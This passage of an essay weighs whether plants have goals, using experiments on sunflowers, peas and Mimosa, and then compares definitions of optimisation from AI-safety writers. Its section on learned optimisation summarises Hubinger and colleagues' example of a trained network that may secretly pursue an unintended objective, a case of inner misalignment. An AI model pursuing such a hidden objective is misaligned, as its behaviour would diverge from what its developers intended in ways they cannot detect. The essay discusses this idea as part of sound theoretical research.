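The economist Paul Samuelson replied in 1963 that a theory implies its own assumptions, so if they are false, the theory is to that extent false too. The philosopher Alan Musgrave argued more usefully in 1981 that some unrealistic assumptions are really claims that something makes no difference. A physicist who ignores the air when a metal ball drops from a roof is claiming that the air hardly affects its fall, which is true of the ball but would be false of a feather. The leaf hypothesis likewise amounts to the claim that leaves would end up in much the same places if they could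 deliberate and move. That is false if somebody builds a wall beside the tree in July, because the leaves on that side will stay in the shade.

We therefore can't tell from the success of an "as if" prediction why it succeeded. To find out, an experimenter has to create conditions in which something that really sought the light would behave differently from something that only appeared to.

### How a shoot bends

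A houseplant bends towards the window because its stem grows unevenly. Proteins called phototropins absorb blue light, and when one side of the stem gets more light than the other, they cause the growth hormone auxin to build up on the shaded side. Cells there lengthen faster than cells on the bright side, which bends the stem. As the stem comes to face the window, the difference in light between the two sides shrinks and the bending stops.

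In 1880 Charles Darwin and his son Francis reported that grass seedlings don't bend toward light if a cap covers their tips, although the bending happens lower down. The shoot therefore has separate parts for sensing light and for moving, unlike the marble in its bowl.

This chain of causes includes no goal, and adding one wouldn't help anybody predict how far the stem will have bent by noon. But the chain doesn't explain why growth speeds up on the shaded side rather than the bright one. Either would be possible, and the roots of some plants do bend away from light. The chain also doesn't explain why plants with quite different mechanisms follow the sun too. Some species do so with pulvini, specialised motor organs that sunflowers lack, as Atamian, Creux and colleagues (2016) note in *Circadian regulation of sunflower heliotropism, floral orientation, and pollinator visits*. Natural selection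 explains both, since plants that turned their leaves to the light caught more of it and left more offspring.

That gives the bending a function, which is to get energy, but its goal may be different. A plant can get about as much energy from a red lamp as from a blue one, but its shoots hardly bend towards red light because phototropins barely absorb it. A blue lamp can make a seedling bend even when it is too faint to sustain it. If a shoot's goal is whatever it follows, its goal is blue light. Outdoors, following blue light also gets the plant energy, because sunlight contains plenty of blue.

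### Sunflowers before dawn

A shoot that bends towards a window responds to light that is already there. Young sunflowers also seem to prepare for light before it arrives. They follow the sun from east to west during the day, then swing back at night, so they face east before sunrise. Stacey Harmer, who led research on this movement, told UC Davis that the plant "anticipates the timing and the direction of dawn".

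Atamian and colleagues first checked whether the movement benefits the plant. Every evening they turned some potted sunflowers through half a circle and, as a control, turned others through a full circle. The half-turned plants ended up with 7.5 per cent less dry mass and 11 per cent less leaf area.

The researchers then looked for what causes the plants to turn back at night. The plants swung back faster in midsummer, when the night lasted 8 hours, than in autumn, when it lasted 12, and in both seasons they faced fully east just before dawn. A timer that started at dusk and always ran at the same speed could not match both night lengths. When the researchers moved three plants from the field to a chamber with a fixed lamp overhead, the plants kept swinging east and west for several days, but the swings got smaller.

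In another chamber, four blue lamps came on in turn to imitate the sun's path. On a 24-hour cycle, the plants leaned furthest west when the lights went out and moved steadily back in the dark. On a 30-hour cycle, with 20 hours of light and 10 of darkness, they no longer leaned furthest when the lights went out, and their movements at night became erratic. The normal pattern returned when the researchers restored the 24-hour cycle.

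These results point to a circadian clock, an internal rhythm of about a day that light can adjust but not lengthen by much. The clock and the light together control growth on the two sides of the stem. The east side grows faster by day, which tips the plant westwards, and the west side grows faster at night, which tips it back. Dwarf sunflowers that can't make enough of the growth hormone gibberellin don't track the sun, but they tracked it for a while after the researchers supplied the hormone.

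A clock is enough to explain the anticipation, and nothing in the experiments requires the plant to compare facing east with facing another way. The best evidence that it doesn't comes from the plants whose pots were turned so that they faced east at nightfall. They still made their usual movement and were facing west at dawn. If they had forecast the result of moving, they would have stayed still.

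However, the clock does more than an inherited reflex. It keeps time with the dawns and dusks the plant has experienced, and it can be wrong, as it was on the 30-hour cycle. The sunflower may therefore represent the time of day without forecasting what its own movements will achieve.

Mature sunflowers stop moving and permanently face east. This seems to be for attracting insects. Atamian and colleagues turned half of a group of flowering plants to face west, and in the early morning pollinators visited the east-facing heads five times as often. East-facing heads also warmed up sooner. West-facing heads got more visits when warmed with portable heaters, but still fewer than east-facing ones, so warmth is only part of the attraction. *East‐facing Helianthus annuus has maximal number and mass of kernel‐filled seeds* describes another possible benefit. In eastern North America, where people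 domesticated sunflowers, afternoons are on average cloudier than mornings, so a head that faces east absorbs more energy. Both benefits could be real, but present benefits alone can't show which of them helped the plant's ancestors.

### Peas that gamble

Efrat Dener, Alex Kacelnik and Hagai Shemesh tested whether plants respond to risk. They grew pea plants with their roots divided between two pots, as the University of Oxford's *Not so pea-brained after all! Pea plants demonstrate ability to 'gamble'* (2016) explains. When one pot was richer in nutrients, the plants grew more roots there. The researchers then gave both pots the same average nutrient level, but kept it constant in one and varied it in the other. The plants grew for three months before the researchers weighed the roots in each pot, according to the science journalist Ashley Taylor in *Evidence of Risk Assessment in Plants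 Reported*.

The plants grew more roots in the variable pot when the average nutrient concentration was below 0.01 grams per litre, and more in the constant pot when it was 0.15 or higher. A theory designed for animals and people predicts this. A plant that can't thrive on the average supply has little to lose by growing roots in the variable pot, which sometimes provides more. When the average is ample, the constant pot is safer because it avoids the risk of a shortage.

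The pea plants did what the theory recommends, but a fixed rule could produce the same pattern. Suppose that each root responds only to the nutrients around it at the moment, and that growth rises slowly at first, then steeply, then levels off. With invented figures, the response might look like this:

| Nutrient level | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Root growth | 0 | 1 | 4 | 7 | 9 | 10 | 10 |

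In poor soil, a pot whose nutrient level stays at 1 produces growth of 1, while a pot that alternates between 0 and 2 produces an average of 2. In rich soil, a pot that stays at 5 produces growth of 10, while one that alternates between 4 and 6 averages 9.5. Roots therefore grow more in the variable pot when nutrients are scarce and more in the constant pot when they are plentiful, although no part of the plant has measured the variation. Dener, Kacelnik and Shemesh allow that effects of this kind, in single roots and in the whole plant, may explain some of their results.

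Economists explain human attitudes to risk with similar curves. But a person's curve describes how she values outcomes that she predicts before she chooses, while the pea's curve describes how it grows in response to nutrients that have already arrived. Because the mathematics is the same, we can't use it to tell whether a system predicts outcomes.

Kacelnik told the University of Oxford that the result doesn't make plants intelligent in the sense we use for humans or other animals. He said nobody yet knew how plants sense variation or whether they are specifically adapted to risk. But he proposed modelling their decisions as one would an intelligent agent's. This is Friedman's method, and it worked well here because it led the researchers to a prediction that most botanists would not have thought of.

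An earlier experiment comes closer to showing foresight. Shemesh, Arbiv and colleagues (2010), in *The Effects of Nutrient Dynamics on Root Patch Choice*, found that peas put more into roots where nutrients were increasing, even when their other roots were in richer soil. They suggest that plants may respond to anticipated as well as current supplies. But a root can detect an increase as it happens. If rising levels usually kept rising in the past, selection could have produced this response without the plant forecasting anything, as it did the spider's web.

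### Mimosa and the falling pot

A plant's clock or fixed responses could have evolved long before that plant sprouted. If a plant can learn, its own past also shapes what it does. Several researchers have looked for evidence that plants learn.

*Mimosa pudica*, the sensitive plant, folds its leaves when touched or jolted. In *Experience teaches plants to learn faster and forget slower*, Gagliano, Renton and colleagues (2014) tested whether it would stop reacting to a harmless fall. They used 56 plants, half in bright light and half in dim, according to the University of Western Australia (2014). They dropped each plant 60 times in a row, and did this seven times in a day. The drop was 15 centimetres, according to Meacham. After four to six drops, plants began to keep their leaves open, and they still ignored the drops 28 days later.

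This looks like *habituation*, the weakening of a response to a stimulus that keeps recurring. To test the obvious alternative, fatigue, the researchers shook plants that had stopped responding to being dropped, and the plants folded their leaves again. *Learning in Plants* describes an earlier experiment with the same logic, in which leaflets that had stopped closing for drops of water still closed at the touch of a finger. These controls are useful but not conclusive, because a tired leaf might still respond to a stronger stimulus. But fatigue is a poor explanation for a change that lasts 28 days.

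If the result is right, Mimosa stores some trace of its past, but the plant need not have concluded that falling is safe. A mechanism that became less sensitive with each jolt would have the same effect without any information about whether the jolts did harm.

### Whether peas learned about a fan

In *conditioning*, an animal comes to respond to a neutral signal because the signal has regularly preceded something that matters to the animal. Ivan Pavlov's dogs, for example, salivated at a sound that had preceded food. *Learning by Association in Plants* (Gagliano, Vyazovskiy and colleagues, 2016) reported the same kind of learning in peas.

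The researchers grew 45 seedlings in the dark, each at the bottom of a Y-shaped tube. Three times a day for three days, a small fan blew down one arm of the tube for 90 minutes. An hour after the fan started, a blue light came on for an hour. For some seedlings the light was always in the same arm as the fan, and for others in the opposite arm. The researchers kept changing which arm had the light, so that only the fan predicted where it would appear.

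On the fourth day the seedlings reached the fork. The 19 control seedlings had neither fan nor light that day, and all of them grew into the arm where the light had last been. The other 26 had only the fan, placed where, in their training, it would have signalled light in the opposite arm. Of the seedlings trained with the light beside the fan, 62 per cent grew into the arm where the fan signalled light, as did 69 per cent of those trained with the light opposite the fan.

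Although the difference from the controls is striking, an even split is a better comparison, because about half the seedlings would have gone the "learned" way by chance if the fan merely disrupted their tendency to grow towards the last light. The percentages correspond to 17 seedlings out of 26, and an even chance would produce at least that many about one time in twelve. In a second experiment, most seedlings again followed the fan, provided that they were trained during the plants' daytime.

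Markel (2020), in *Lack of evidence for associative learning in pea plants*, repeated the experiment with more plants and had an independent observer score them without knowing how each had been trained. Trained seedlings did not differ significantly from controls, whether the light and fan were in the same arm (61 trained, 60 controls) or in opposite arms (42 trained, 40 controls). Unlike the original controls, these showed only a slight tendency to grow towards where the light had last been.

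Gagliano, Vyazovskiy and colleagues (2020), in *Comment on 'Lack of evidence for associative learning in pea plants'*, replied that the weak response to light made the test unsuitable, just as Pavlov could not have conditioned dogs that didn't salivate at food. They suspected that light had leaked between tubes placed too close together. Markel (2020), in *Response to comment on 'Lack of evidence for associative learning in pea plants'*, accepted that the weak response made learning harder to detect but denied that stray light explained it, because nearly all the light reaching a seedling came from its own tube. Markel found it surprising that the original controls had been so consistent. In *Arabidopsis*, a small plant that biologists often study, bending has barely begun after an hour of light. Yet every original control grew towards the arm that had been lit for an hour the previous day,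 although earlier sessions had lit the other arm.

Neither result settles the question. Markel used a different variety of pea and had to exclude about 40 per cent of the plants because they grew too fast or too slowly. But the evidence for learning is now weak. *Learning by Association in Plants*, an entry in FORRT's register of replications, records only one independent repetition, Markel's, which failed to reproduce the original result.

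Researchers sympathetic to plant learning have also had trouble repeating the experiment. The MINT Lab's *A case study of learning in plants* lists 11 problems that the lab's members met when they tried. According to the lab's page at the University of Murcia, the set-up can neither establish learning nor rule it out, because nobody can watch a seedling inside an opaque tube. The lab planned a new version with time-lapse photography and a method published in advance.

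More recently, *Short-term transcriptional memory and association-forming ability of tomato plants* (2025) reports that after a single session pairing ultrasound with drought, one stimulus alone produced the gene activity that normally went with the other. The researchers say further work is needed to determine how long such an association lasts. They measured gene activity, not what the plants did, so even if the result holds up, it would not show that a plant uses an association to get something.

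### The argument over plant intelligence

The botanist Anthony Trewavas holds that plants are intelligent and, Okasha notes, insists that he means this literally. The philosopher Paco Calvo defends a similar view. Their case depends more on the range of things plants do than on any one experiment. Plants combine many signals to adjust their growth to light, neighbours, water and attack. If intelligence is the ability to vary one's behaviour to suit the circumstances, plants have it. Okasha thinks such arguments deserve consideration, but he doubts that the inner states involved are mental representations. He also warns that much behaviour is flexible only within narrow limits, as the sunflowers in the turned pots show.

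Lincoln Taiz and other plant biologists published the best-known reply in 2019. According to Mongabay's *Are plants conscious?* (2019), they argue that consciousness requires a structurally complex brain and that plants have nothing like one. Gagliano answered that criteria designed for animals can't simply be applied to plants. In *Debunking a myth*, Taiz and colleagues go through the opposing claims one at a time. On learning, they cite a review that found mixed results in the older experiments and no replication of any positive result.

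The two sides are partly arguing about different things, since a plant could be intelligent in Trewavas's sense without being conscious. A chess program also has a goal, in at least one sense, without being conscious. So even if Taiz and colleagues are right about brains, they have refuted only the view that plants have goals *because* they have minds.

Researchers also largely agree about what plants do. When a caterpillar bites a leaf, a wound signal sets off a wave of calcium that travels to distant leaves and switches on their defences. *Plant Behaviour, Adaptive Plasticity and Evolution* (September 2026) points out that nobody seriously disputes this, and that the disagreement is over whether to call it cognition or sophisticated physiology. "Intelligent" doesn't seem to have a shared meaning that could settle the matter. *Understanding interdisciplinary perspectives of plant intelligence*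 (2022) reports a survey that mixed examples of plant behaviour the researchers considered intelligent with examples they considered mere behaviour. Only two of roughly 180 people classified them as the researchers had.

### Dretske on reasons

Sehon denies that a plant is an agent and regards its turning as a mere tropism, a mechanical response. The philosopher Fred Dretske reached a similar conclusion by a better argument, which he made in *Explaining Behavior* (1988) and applied to plants in a 1999 article. He accepted that plants behave, and that they contain states which carry information and control what the plants do. One of his examples was the scarlet gilia, a wildflower that turns from red to white in midsummer. Hummingbirds, which favour red flowers, leave at about that time, and the hawkmoths that remain favour white.

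A state inside the plant registers the season and causes the change of colour. On Dretske's account, the state has this effect because the plant inherited the connection from ancestors that had reproduced more successfully with it. What the state indicates about the season helps to explain why such plants exist, but it doesn't explain why this plant changes colour, because the plant would do the same if the hawkmoths had died out the year before. The behaviour can therefore be explained by what selection favoured, but the plant has no reason of its own.

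Dretske contrasted this with learning. When a rat learns that a tone means food, the inner state that registers the tone comes to control the rat's movements because of what the tone has indicated in that rat's own life. He thought this is how information becomes an individual's reason for acting.

His argument makes the pea experiment more important than the dispute about brains. If a seedling grew towards a fan because the fan had signalled light during its own three days of training, it would meet much of Dretske's condition for acting on a reason, even without neurons. If Markel's result is right, there is no evidence that this happened, and the pea is like the gilia. Habituation in Mimosa is a weaker case, because a leaf can respond less after every jolt without linking the jolt to anything else.

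One objection is that Dretske's standard for acting for a reason is too strict. Swallows presumably inherit much of their tendency to fly south. A person may have inherited a fear of heights and still step back from a cliff for a reason. Dretske could reply that she also has beliefs about cliffs that she acquired herself. That reply treats inherited behaviour the same way in animals and plants, which seems right.

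### One sunflower and several definitions

This section applies the main definitions of a goal to a young sunflower, first as it follows the sun and then as it turns back at night.

| What a goal requires | Following the sun by day | Turning east at night |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting outcomes and choosing among them | No | No |
| Value from the agent's own point of view | No, according to Sehon | No, according to Sehon |
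| An inner representation of the end | Doubtful | Arguable |
| Steering by negative feedback | Partly | No |
| Plasticity and persistence | Yes, within limits | Hardly |
| An endpoint and an evolved program | Yes | Yes |
| An end that is good for the organism | Yes | Yes |

By day, light on the stem helps correct the plant's direction, so the movement involves feedback, although the clock contributes too. At night there is no sunlight to correct it, so Rosenblueth and colleagues would have to treat the plant's return to the east like a snake's strike, which runs its course without correction. Yet the return looks more like foresight than any other part of the cycle, and it provides the strongest case for an inner representation, because the clock is tracking the time until a dawn that hasn't happened yet. Even there, the clock represents the hour, and it is less clear that anything in the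 plant represents facing east.

Mayr's definition is the broadest, because it requires only an endpoint and an inherited program that leads to it. Both movements also meet Bedau's definition, since catching light is good for a sunflower. Neither definition would lead anyone to expect how the plants in the turned pots moved. Someone told only that the sunflower's goal at night is to face the dawn would predict that a plant already facing east would stay still, but those plants turned away every night.

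## Definitions of optimisation that need no mind

A sunflower usually ends the night facing east, whether or not anything in it has that goal. Several writers, most of them interested in AI safety, have defined optimisation by such results, so that nobody has to decide first whether a system has a mind.

### Problems and processes

An *optimisation problem* is a mathematical object consisting of variables, an objective function that scores each choice of values for them, and constraints that rule out some choices (*Rethinking Optimization*, 2025). The solution is the remaining choice with the best score. Nothing in the problem happens over time, and the solution is the same whether or not anyone looks for it.

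An *optimisation process* is a process in the world that brings about a solution, or a near-solution, to a problem. Showing that a process has done this requires stating the problem properly. *Optimization principles, revisited* (Bialek, 2026) gives the example of an insect's eye, which has many small lenses that each supply roughly one pixel. Smaller lenses give finer pixels but spread the light more, which blurs the image. If a lens has width *d*, the head has radius *R* and the light has wavelength *λ*, the pixels limit detail to an angle of about *d*/*R* and the blur limits it to about *λ*/*d*. The best compromise is where the two are equal, which makes *d* the square root of *λR*. For green light and a head 2 millimetres across, that is about 0.02 millimetres.

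Horace Barlow measured museum specimens and found that lens width does rise with the square root of head size. An insect with a head four times as wide has lenses about twice as wide. The problem omits the advantage of a wider lens in dim light, which is that it catches more light. Only big, slow insects that fly in bright sun should reach the limit, and Bialek says this is roughly what happens.

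He doesn't think such successes show that evolution always finds the optimum. He also points out that a good score means little if random mechanisms would have scored nearly as well.

### Optimisation power in bits

The best-known measure of optimisation starts from that comparison with chance. In *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), Yudkowsky proposed listing the possible outcomes, giving each a weight, ranking them, and asking how likely a random outcome would be to do at least as well as the actual one:

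optimisation power = −log₂(share of possible outcomes ranked at least as high as the actual one)

With 1,024 equally weighted outcomes, the best scores 10 bits, because only 1/1,024 of the outcomes are at least as good and each bit represents a halving of that share. The 512th scores 1 bit and the worst scores 0. In an example from *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), the second-best of eight outcomes scores 2 bits.

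The formula doesn't supply the ranking it needs. If the earlier population of enzyme-making cooperators and defectors has 1,023 microbes, the number of defectors can be anything from 0 to 1,023, which makes 1,024 possible outcomes. Selection brings about the one in which all are defectors. If we rank the outcomes by the number of defectors, selection scores 10 bits. Ranking them by the population's mean fitness reverses the order, so the same outcome scores 0.

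The formula doesn't supply the weights either. We gave each number of defectors the same weight, but we could treat each microbe as a coin toss. All 1,023 tosses then have to come out the same way, and selection scores 1,023 bits instead of 10. With continuous quantities, the score can be infinite. Altair's *Draft: Introduction to optimization* (2023) gives the example of numbers between 0 and 1, weighted evenly, with lower ones ranked higher. A result of exactly 0 scores infinitely many bits. An ideal marble that stopped at exactly the lowest point of its bowl would also score infinitely many bits, by the same reasoning.

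Sometimes the circumstances suggest which ranking or weights to use. An engineer can supply the ranking for a missile, and *Towards Measures of Optimisation* takes the weights from what we would expect if nobody acted, or if somebody took a default action. But *What does it mean for a system to compute?* (2025) observes that we have no objective function to rely on for the vast majority of systems that nobody built. Neuroscientists who set an animal a task and assume its brain performs it optimally have chosen the objective themselves.

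Yudkowsky knew that an arbitrary ranking can make a random outcome look optimised. Suppose 30 tosses of a coin produce a random-looking sequence. If we rank that sequence first, it scores 30 bits, but writing down the ranking takes as long as writing down the sequence, so we have explained nothing. He therefore accepts a ranking only if it shortens the total description of what we observe. By the same test, we should not say that a coin that always lands heads wants to land heads, because "it always lands heads" is a shorter description.

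In *Optimization*, a page he last edited in May 2026, Yudkowsky calls optimisation a viewpoint we take on a process. We can't easily predict the next move of Stockfish, a very strong chess program, but we can easily predict that it will beat us. We can predict the path of a ball rolling down a rugged mountain from the slope under it, but we would be wrong to assume that it would steer round pits to reach the bottom quickly. He therefore counts Stockfish as more of an optimiser than the ball. He also counts natural selection as an optimiser, with an implicit preference for better replicators. This fits the microbes, since defectors replicate better even as mean fitness falls.

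Readers of the 2008 essay raised two further difficulties. First, the measure does not account for how many attempts a process makes. A machine that draws a thousand outcomes at random and keeps the best will typically score 10 or 11 bits. Yudkowsky replied to a similar complaint that effort is a separate matter that depends on the search method. Second, a high score need not be evidence of an optimiser. If we knew that any optimiser in the area would score at least 100 bits, a 10-bit result would be evidence that none was there, even though chance produces such a result only once in 1,024 tries.

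The mathematical paper *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (July 2026) defines power as a property of the process instead of the outcome. It defines an optimiser as something that turns a starting probability distribution into one that favours higher scores, and that changes nothing at power zero. One example is the *Boltzmann optimiser*, which multiplies the probability of each state by *e*^(*k* × score), where *k* is the power, and then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. If four equally likely states have scores of 0, 1, 2 and 3, the best state ends up with a probability of 64 per cent at a power of 1, and more than 99.99 per cent at a power of 10.

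Natural selection fits this definition exactly in the simplest case, where microbes copy themselves and each type has a fixed fitness. Every generation multiplies each type's share by its fitness, then rescales the shares to sum to one. Selection is then a Boltzmann optimiser whose score is the logarithm of fitness and whose power is the number of generations. When fitness depends on which other types are present, as with the cooperators, the score changes as selection proceeds, and selection no longer fits the definition.

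### Systems that return to a target

*The ground of optimization* (Flint, 2020) defines an *optimizing system* as one that tends to move towards a small set of target states from anywhere in a larger set of starting states, the *basin of attraction*, and keeps doing so despite disturbances. This definition does not use the comparison with chance. The system includes both what does the optimising and what it works on, so we don't have to separate an agent from its surroundings.

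His first example is a computer finding the square root of two. The program looks for the number *x* that minimises (*x*² − 2)². It starts with a guess, calculates the slope of the function there, takes a step downhill and repeats. From a guess of 1, with steps of a suitable size, it goes to 1.2, 1.334, 1.393, 1.410 and 1.413. If someone then changes the estimate to 1.6, it goes to 1.421, 1.415 and 1.414. The program recovers from the change, whereas most programs would give a wrong answer or crash if someone changed a variable halfway through.

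Flint says that the first guess can be any number, which isn't quite right. The program reaches minus the square root of two if it starts at −1, and it stays at 0 if it starts there, because the slope is flat. The basin of first guesses that lead to the positive root therefore has edges, as Flint says all basins do.

Like a marble in a bowl, a ball in a valley is an optimizing system, though it won't reach the bottom if someone changes it into a cube. If we add a robot whose goal is to get the ball to the bottom, the system can overcome more obstacles, because the robot will lift the ball over a barrier. Flint thinks the two systems differ in degree. But the robot also adds new weaknesses, since changing one memory cell could disable it or make it carry the ball uphill.

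Flint's most interesting case is a tree in a sealed patch of fertile ground. It grows towards its full size from a seed or a sapling, and it keeps growing if someone moves the soil, strips some leaves or cuts off a branch. Many trees will even sprout again from the stump. The tree can't be divided into a part that optimises and a part that is optimised. Natural selection explains where the tree came from but isn't at work inside the patch, and the DNA can't grow anything without the rest of the cell. Flint thinks people look for a central mind with intentions because they project their picture of themselves onto the tree.

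Moving billiard balls do not meet the definition, because if someone shifts one of them, they all come to rest somewhere else. A satellite does not meet it either, because after a push it stays in its new orbit.

Under Flint's definition, natural selection can be an optimising system even when it lowers mean fitness. Any mixture of the microbes that includes a defector ends up all defectors, which is the state with the lowest mean fitness, and if somebody adds cooperators, selection removes them again. That state is the system's target, so the claim that evolution optimises can be literally true in Flint's sense without implying that it optimises fitness.

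### Objections to Flint's definition

The AI researcher Vanessa Kosoy objected that the definition isn't new. Mathematicians call a set of states an attractor if a system approaches it from many starting points and returns to it after small disturbances. She added that the clause about disturbances is redundant, since a disturbed system that is still in the basin just has a new starting point. Flint had already said that the two ideas are very close. If the definition restates a known idea, its value depends on whether it helps to sort real cases.

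Kosoy's more serious complaint was that Flint treats agents as a special kind of optimizing system but doesn't explain what makes them special. She thinks it is their ability to learn. An agent can bring about an outcome in a whole range of worlds without knowing beforehand which one it is in, whereas the ball depends on its particular valley. Without this condition, she argued, the study of dangerous optimisers would have to include pandemics and runaway global warming, which call for quite different remedies. The rats that learned which lever gave food come closer to her standard than the tree does. Her objection limits what Flint's definition is useful for, but someone who wants to know whether trees optimise can accept the objection and still use the definition.

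Another reader pointed out that the definition excludes a program that solves a problem in one step. To minimise *x*² − 6*x* + 10, a program can work out that the slope is 2*x* − 6, set this to zero and print 3. It has no gradually improving estimate that could be disturbed. The definition may also pick out the wrong thing. If a program uses Flint's method to find the square root in the quadratic formula, it counts as optimising because of that small step, although its user cares about solving the equation. The objection seems right. A process can solve an optimisation problem without being an optimizing system, and vice versa.

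The word "small" is also unclear, because Flint doesn't say how to measure the size of a set of states. Suppose a program only sets a variable to zero. The variable has one target value and 256 possible starting values if it takes up 8 bits of memory, or about 18 quintillion starting values if it takes up 64. By that count, the 64-bit program optimises far more, though it is just as trivial. Changing the weights in the microbe example had the same effect.

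An engineer at Johns Hopkins University showed that whether something counts as an optimizing system also depends on where one draws the system's boundary. Thin air slowly drags a satellite down, so a satellite without thrusters is an optimizing system, like the ball, if the target is a heap of scrap on the ground. If the satellite has thrusters that correct its orbit, it is an optimizing system with the orbit as its target, and the drag becomes the disturbance.

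Some goals have no set of target states. Someone who wants to travel as fast as possible, for example, will try to go faster from any speed. A ranking of states handles such goals better, and Dovetail, a research group that studies the theory of agents, defines an optimising system as one whose state moves up a given ranking. Flint worries that for any system, one can find a ranking that it climbs. In *Defining optimization*, Dovetail acknowledges that no formal definition is generally accepted. The group is content to count every attractor as a case of optimisation, and considers agents the more interesting cases.

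*Agnosiophobia in a virtual agent* (2026) discusses Francis Heylighen's 2023 proposal to define goal-directedness by attractors, but only in systems that need a continuing flow of energy, as living bodies do. This restriction excludes a ball in a bowl. It also excludes the creatures in Lenia, a computer simulation in which patterns on a grid hold together, move about and recover from damage, because Lenia has no quantity that corresponds to energy. The paper suggests grading systems by the complexity of their attractors instead, which would put the ball and the creatures on one scale. Its experiments covered only four creatures and one kind of disturbance, and it leaves open whether the shape of a basin of attraction is enough to measure goal-directedness.

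### Bottle caps and inner search

Daniel Filan, who works on AI safety, asked whether a bottle cap is an optimiser. Without the cap, the water would probably spill or evaporate. Suppose that an open bottle in a rucksack would still be full at the end of a walk one time in a thousand. If we rank outcomes by how much water is left, the cap scores about 10 bits of optimisation, even though it only stays in place.

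Yudkowsky can exclude the bottle cap as an optimiser because "a rigid lid that fits tightly" is a shorter description than one about what the cap achieves. Flint excludes it because the water starts in the bottle and stays there, so the target set is as large as the basin, and if a drop gets out, nothing brings it back. But Flint's reason excludes too much. One reader imagined an advanced AI whose only aim is to keep a chess set in a certain position, and which loses interest once someone has disturbed it. The AI might go to great lengths to guard the board, but like the cap, it has no tendency to restore the target state once it is lost.

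Filan also asked whether the liver optimises a person's income, since someone without a working liver earns nothing. Flint answered that only whole systems optimise, and that asking which part does it is like asking whether the planet or the star does the orbiting. Filan replied that a liver clearly is an optimiser, because it reliably keeps various things in the body constant, and that he was asking only whether it optimises *income*. Filan's reply is more convincing, because a physiologist can test a liver's responses without including the owner's employer in the system.

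In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) use the bottle cap to argue that whether a system optimises depends on its internal workings. They define an *optimizer* as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score high on an objective function it explicitly represents. The cap is *optimized* to keep water in the bottle, but it isn't an optimizer, because its designer did the searching.

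On this definition, whether a system optimises depends on how it works inside, so its behaviour alone can't settle the question. Hubinger and colleagues apply the distinction to neural networks, the programs behind most modern AI, which contain millions or billions of adjustable numbers. Training adjusts these numbers until the network does well at some task. The resulting network has usually just been optimised, as a bottle cap has, but it could also run its own search for ways to meet its own objective. They imagine a program trained to find the door in mazes where the door is always red. It might learn to look for doors or for red things, and nobody could tell which until it encountered a blue door.

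They similarly say that most organisms, including plants, follow rules that evolution selected in advance and aren't trying to achieve anything, while humans also search among plans. This is close to the strict view that goals require forecasting, except that the definition doesn't require consciousness.

Taken strictly, Hubinger and colleagues' definition of an optimiser excludes natural selection, because no part of natural selection represents inclusive fitness, explicitly or otherwise. Yet their main example of an optimiser that produced other optimisers is evolution, which they describe as selecting organisms by their inclusive fitness. They call the comparison an evocative analogy and don't expect it to withstand close scrutiny. The definition also excludes the program that solves for *x* by algebra, because it tries no candidates. In a footnote they say they don't know whether search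 is necessary, or sufficient, for a system to pursue a coherent objective.

### Selection and control

In *Selection vs Control*, Demski (2019) replied that Hubinger and colleagues had defined only one of two things that people call optimisation. In *selection*, a process tries options, finds out how good each is, and keeps the best. Bad options waste only the time spent on them. In *control*, a process gets one attempt. A heat-seeking missile can't fly ten routes and keep the one that hit, so it has to correct its course on the way. *Control vs Selection* (2024) illustrates the difference with a device that could carry someone to any point in space and back. With it, a person could find the missile's target by selection.

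The distinction explains why bits are easier to count in some cases than in others. A selection process has an actual list of options, so one can compare its choice with a random pick. A missile takes a single path and its alternatives are only hypothetical, so someone has to decide which of them to count and what an unguided missile would have done.

Demski thinks that control can be powerful without search. He compares a plant to a very complicated thermostat, with many sensors and no single place that stores its target. A chess program combines control and search. Each move in a real game is final, so the program is a controller, but it chooses each move by searching through possible continuations. One can judge it both by how well it picks the best option in its own model of the game and by whether it wins.

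The table applies the four definitions to natural selection, a thermostat and a *planner*, meaning a consequentialist reasoner.

| Definition | Natural selection | Thermostat | Planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky: a result that chance would rarely match | High for spreading defectors, zero for mean fitness | High for closeness to the set point | High for its own goal, if its forecasts are good |
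| Flint: reliable movement to a small target | Yes, where the population settles | Yes, together with the room | Yes, together with what it acts on |
| Hubinger and colleagues: internal search for a represented objective | No, strictly | No, as it doesn't search | Yes |
| Demski: selection or control | Selection | Control | Selection inside control |

Demski had difficulty drawing an exact line between selection and control. He considered saying that only the final choice matters in selection, while every step matters in control. But natural selection never finishes, and each of its trials is an animal that lives or dies. He still classes it as selection, and suggests that the two terms may describe ways of analysing a system more than kinds of system.

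Douglas (2026), in *Optimisation: Selective versus Predictive*, separates things that achieve an outcome because they predict how to, such as a hacker breaking into a computer, from things that achieve it because a process selected them for it, such as bacteria that resist antibiotics. The second group are pseudoconsequentialists. This differs from Demski's similar-sounding distinction, because Douglas classes a planner as predictive while Demski classes its inner search as selection. Douglas warns that people tend to see too much intention in selected behaviour and to underestimate the work that went into it. For example, a custom that nobody can justify may have survived where many others failed.

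Readers asked Douglas whether training a neural network is selection. The usual method, *gradient descent*, works like Flint's program for the square root. It keeps one set of numbers and calculates which way to change them, so it has no population of candidates to reject. One reply was that it selects among all the small steps it could take. That describes the mathematics fairly, but it stretches "selection" far beyond trying options and keeping the best.

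A theorem that Hugo Touchette and Seth Lloyd published in 2000, the subject of a December 2025 post called *When bits of optimization imply bits of modeling*, separates the thermostat from the marble more clearly than any of these distinctions. It says that each bit of information a controller has about a system allows it to remove at most one more bit of uncertainty than it could have removed blind. Suppose a switch is equally likely to be on or off, and somebody wants it on. If she can push it to "on" from either position, she doesn't need to know where it is. If she can only flip it or leave it, she has to look first, because flipping it blindly leaves it equally likely to be on or off.

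The bowl works like the push, since nothing in it measures where the marble is. The thermostat is more like the person who can only flip the switch. A heater that ran for the same time every day would warm every room, but their temperatures would differ as much as before. To bring them all to 20 degrees, the thermostat has to measure each one. The only information it needs is the room's current temperature, so it doesn't have to forecast.

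## Rivers, soap films and entropy: whether physical processes optimise

The water in a river reliably ends up lower than it started, though nothing in the river measures its height. Tim Tyler, who writes about evolution and the origin of life, calls this optimisation. He made the claim in *could markets be called optimization proccesses*, a LessWrong discussion from May 2010 or later, where he said the whole world is an optimisation process. When a reader called shadow asked what the water optimises, Tyler answered entropy.

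### Why water stays at the bottom

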